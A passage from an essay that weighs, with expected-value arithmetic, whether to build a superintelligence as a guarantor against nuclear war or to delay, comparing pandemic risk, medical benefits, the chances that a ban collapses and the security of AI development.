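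Other dangers could reverse the result. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 this century, more than thirty times his figure for nuclear war. If that risk stayed the same and a guarantor removed it too, a guarantor with a 10 per cent risk of causing disaster would break even after about 300 years. The case for a guarantor would then rest mostly on preventing pandemics rather than nuclear war. The guarantor would also need much wider powers, since a small laboratory can make a biological weapon. A system that monitors every laboratory is more dangerous in the wrong hands than one that counts missiles.

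A superintelligence might also bring large benefits, above all in medicine. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and preventing even a small fraction of those deaths would save far more lives than ending an expected toll of 25,000 a year from nuclear war. But a superintelligence would not need to control anyone's weapons to cure diseases, so these benefits are a reason to build one safely but not to make it a guarantor.

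The comparison also assumes that humanity can choose whether to build a superintelligence. Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If companies are going to build one anyway, the world will bear most of the danger of misalignment whether or not the system ever enforces a peace. The comparison would then need to count only the extra risk of giving it the decisive weapons.

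### Never, or not yet

Giving up superintelligence forever and waiting until it is safe both begin with not building it, but their long-run consequences are very different. If nuclear war had a constant 0.1 per cent chance per century of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, the risk would reach 9.5 per cent over 10,000 years and near certainty over a million. Giving up superintelligence forever would also mean losing all its other benefits. A hundred-year wait would add only 0.1 per cent to the risk. If researchers used that century to cut the guarantor's own risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the total would be about 1.1 per cent.

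Waiting is worthwhile even if the guarantor becomes safer only slowly. On Ord's figure for nuclear risk, another year of delay is justified if it lowers the guarantor's risk by as little as 0.001 percentage points. Reducing that risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would justify waiting up to 9,500 years. The limit falls to 950 years if the nuclear risk is ten times higher, and to about 90 if it is a hundred times higher.

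Waiting would also harm people alive today in other ways. Over 50 years, the chance of a war that kills at least 10 million people is between 2.5 and 12 per cent, based on the two main survey medians. Going without new medicine could do more harm. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent a third of all deaths, or 20 million a year. If waiting cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 1 per cent, it would save 720 million expected lives among people now living, as many as would be lost in 36 years without the superintelligence. Someone who gives no weight to future generations should therefore accept a delay of decades but not of centuries.

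A temporary agreement is also much easier to keep than a permanent one. If a ban on superintelligence had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and almost none of lasting 500. The temptation to break it would probably grow as computers got cheaper, and a permanent ban might need its own guarantor.

Even a short delay will be hard to arrange. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly a year. He admits that few people share this view, and he doubts that development will slow soon (Nichols 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). However, Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve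 safety.

Delay could do harm if only the careful developers waited. Christiano worries that if one country's companies slowed down, a rival could steal their models and race ahead. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to check each other's AI projects, which is harder than counting missile silos. Governments could also make the wait less dangerous by reducing nuclear risk. If they halved the annual existential risk from nuclear war, humanity could spend twice as long making a superintelligence safe for the same total nuclear risk.
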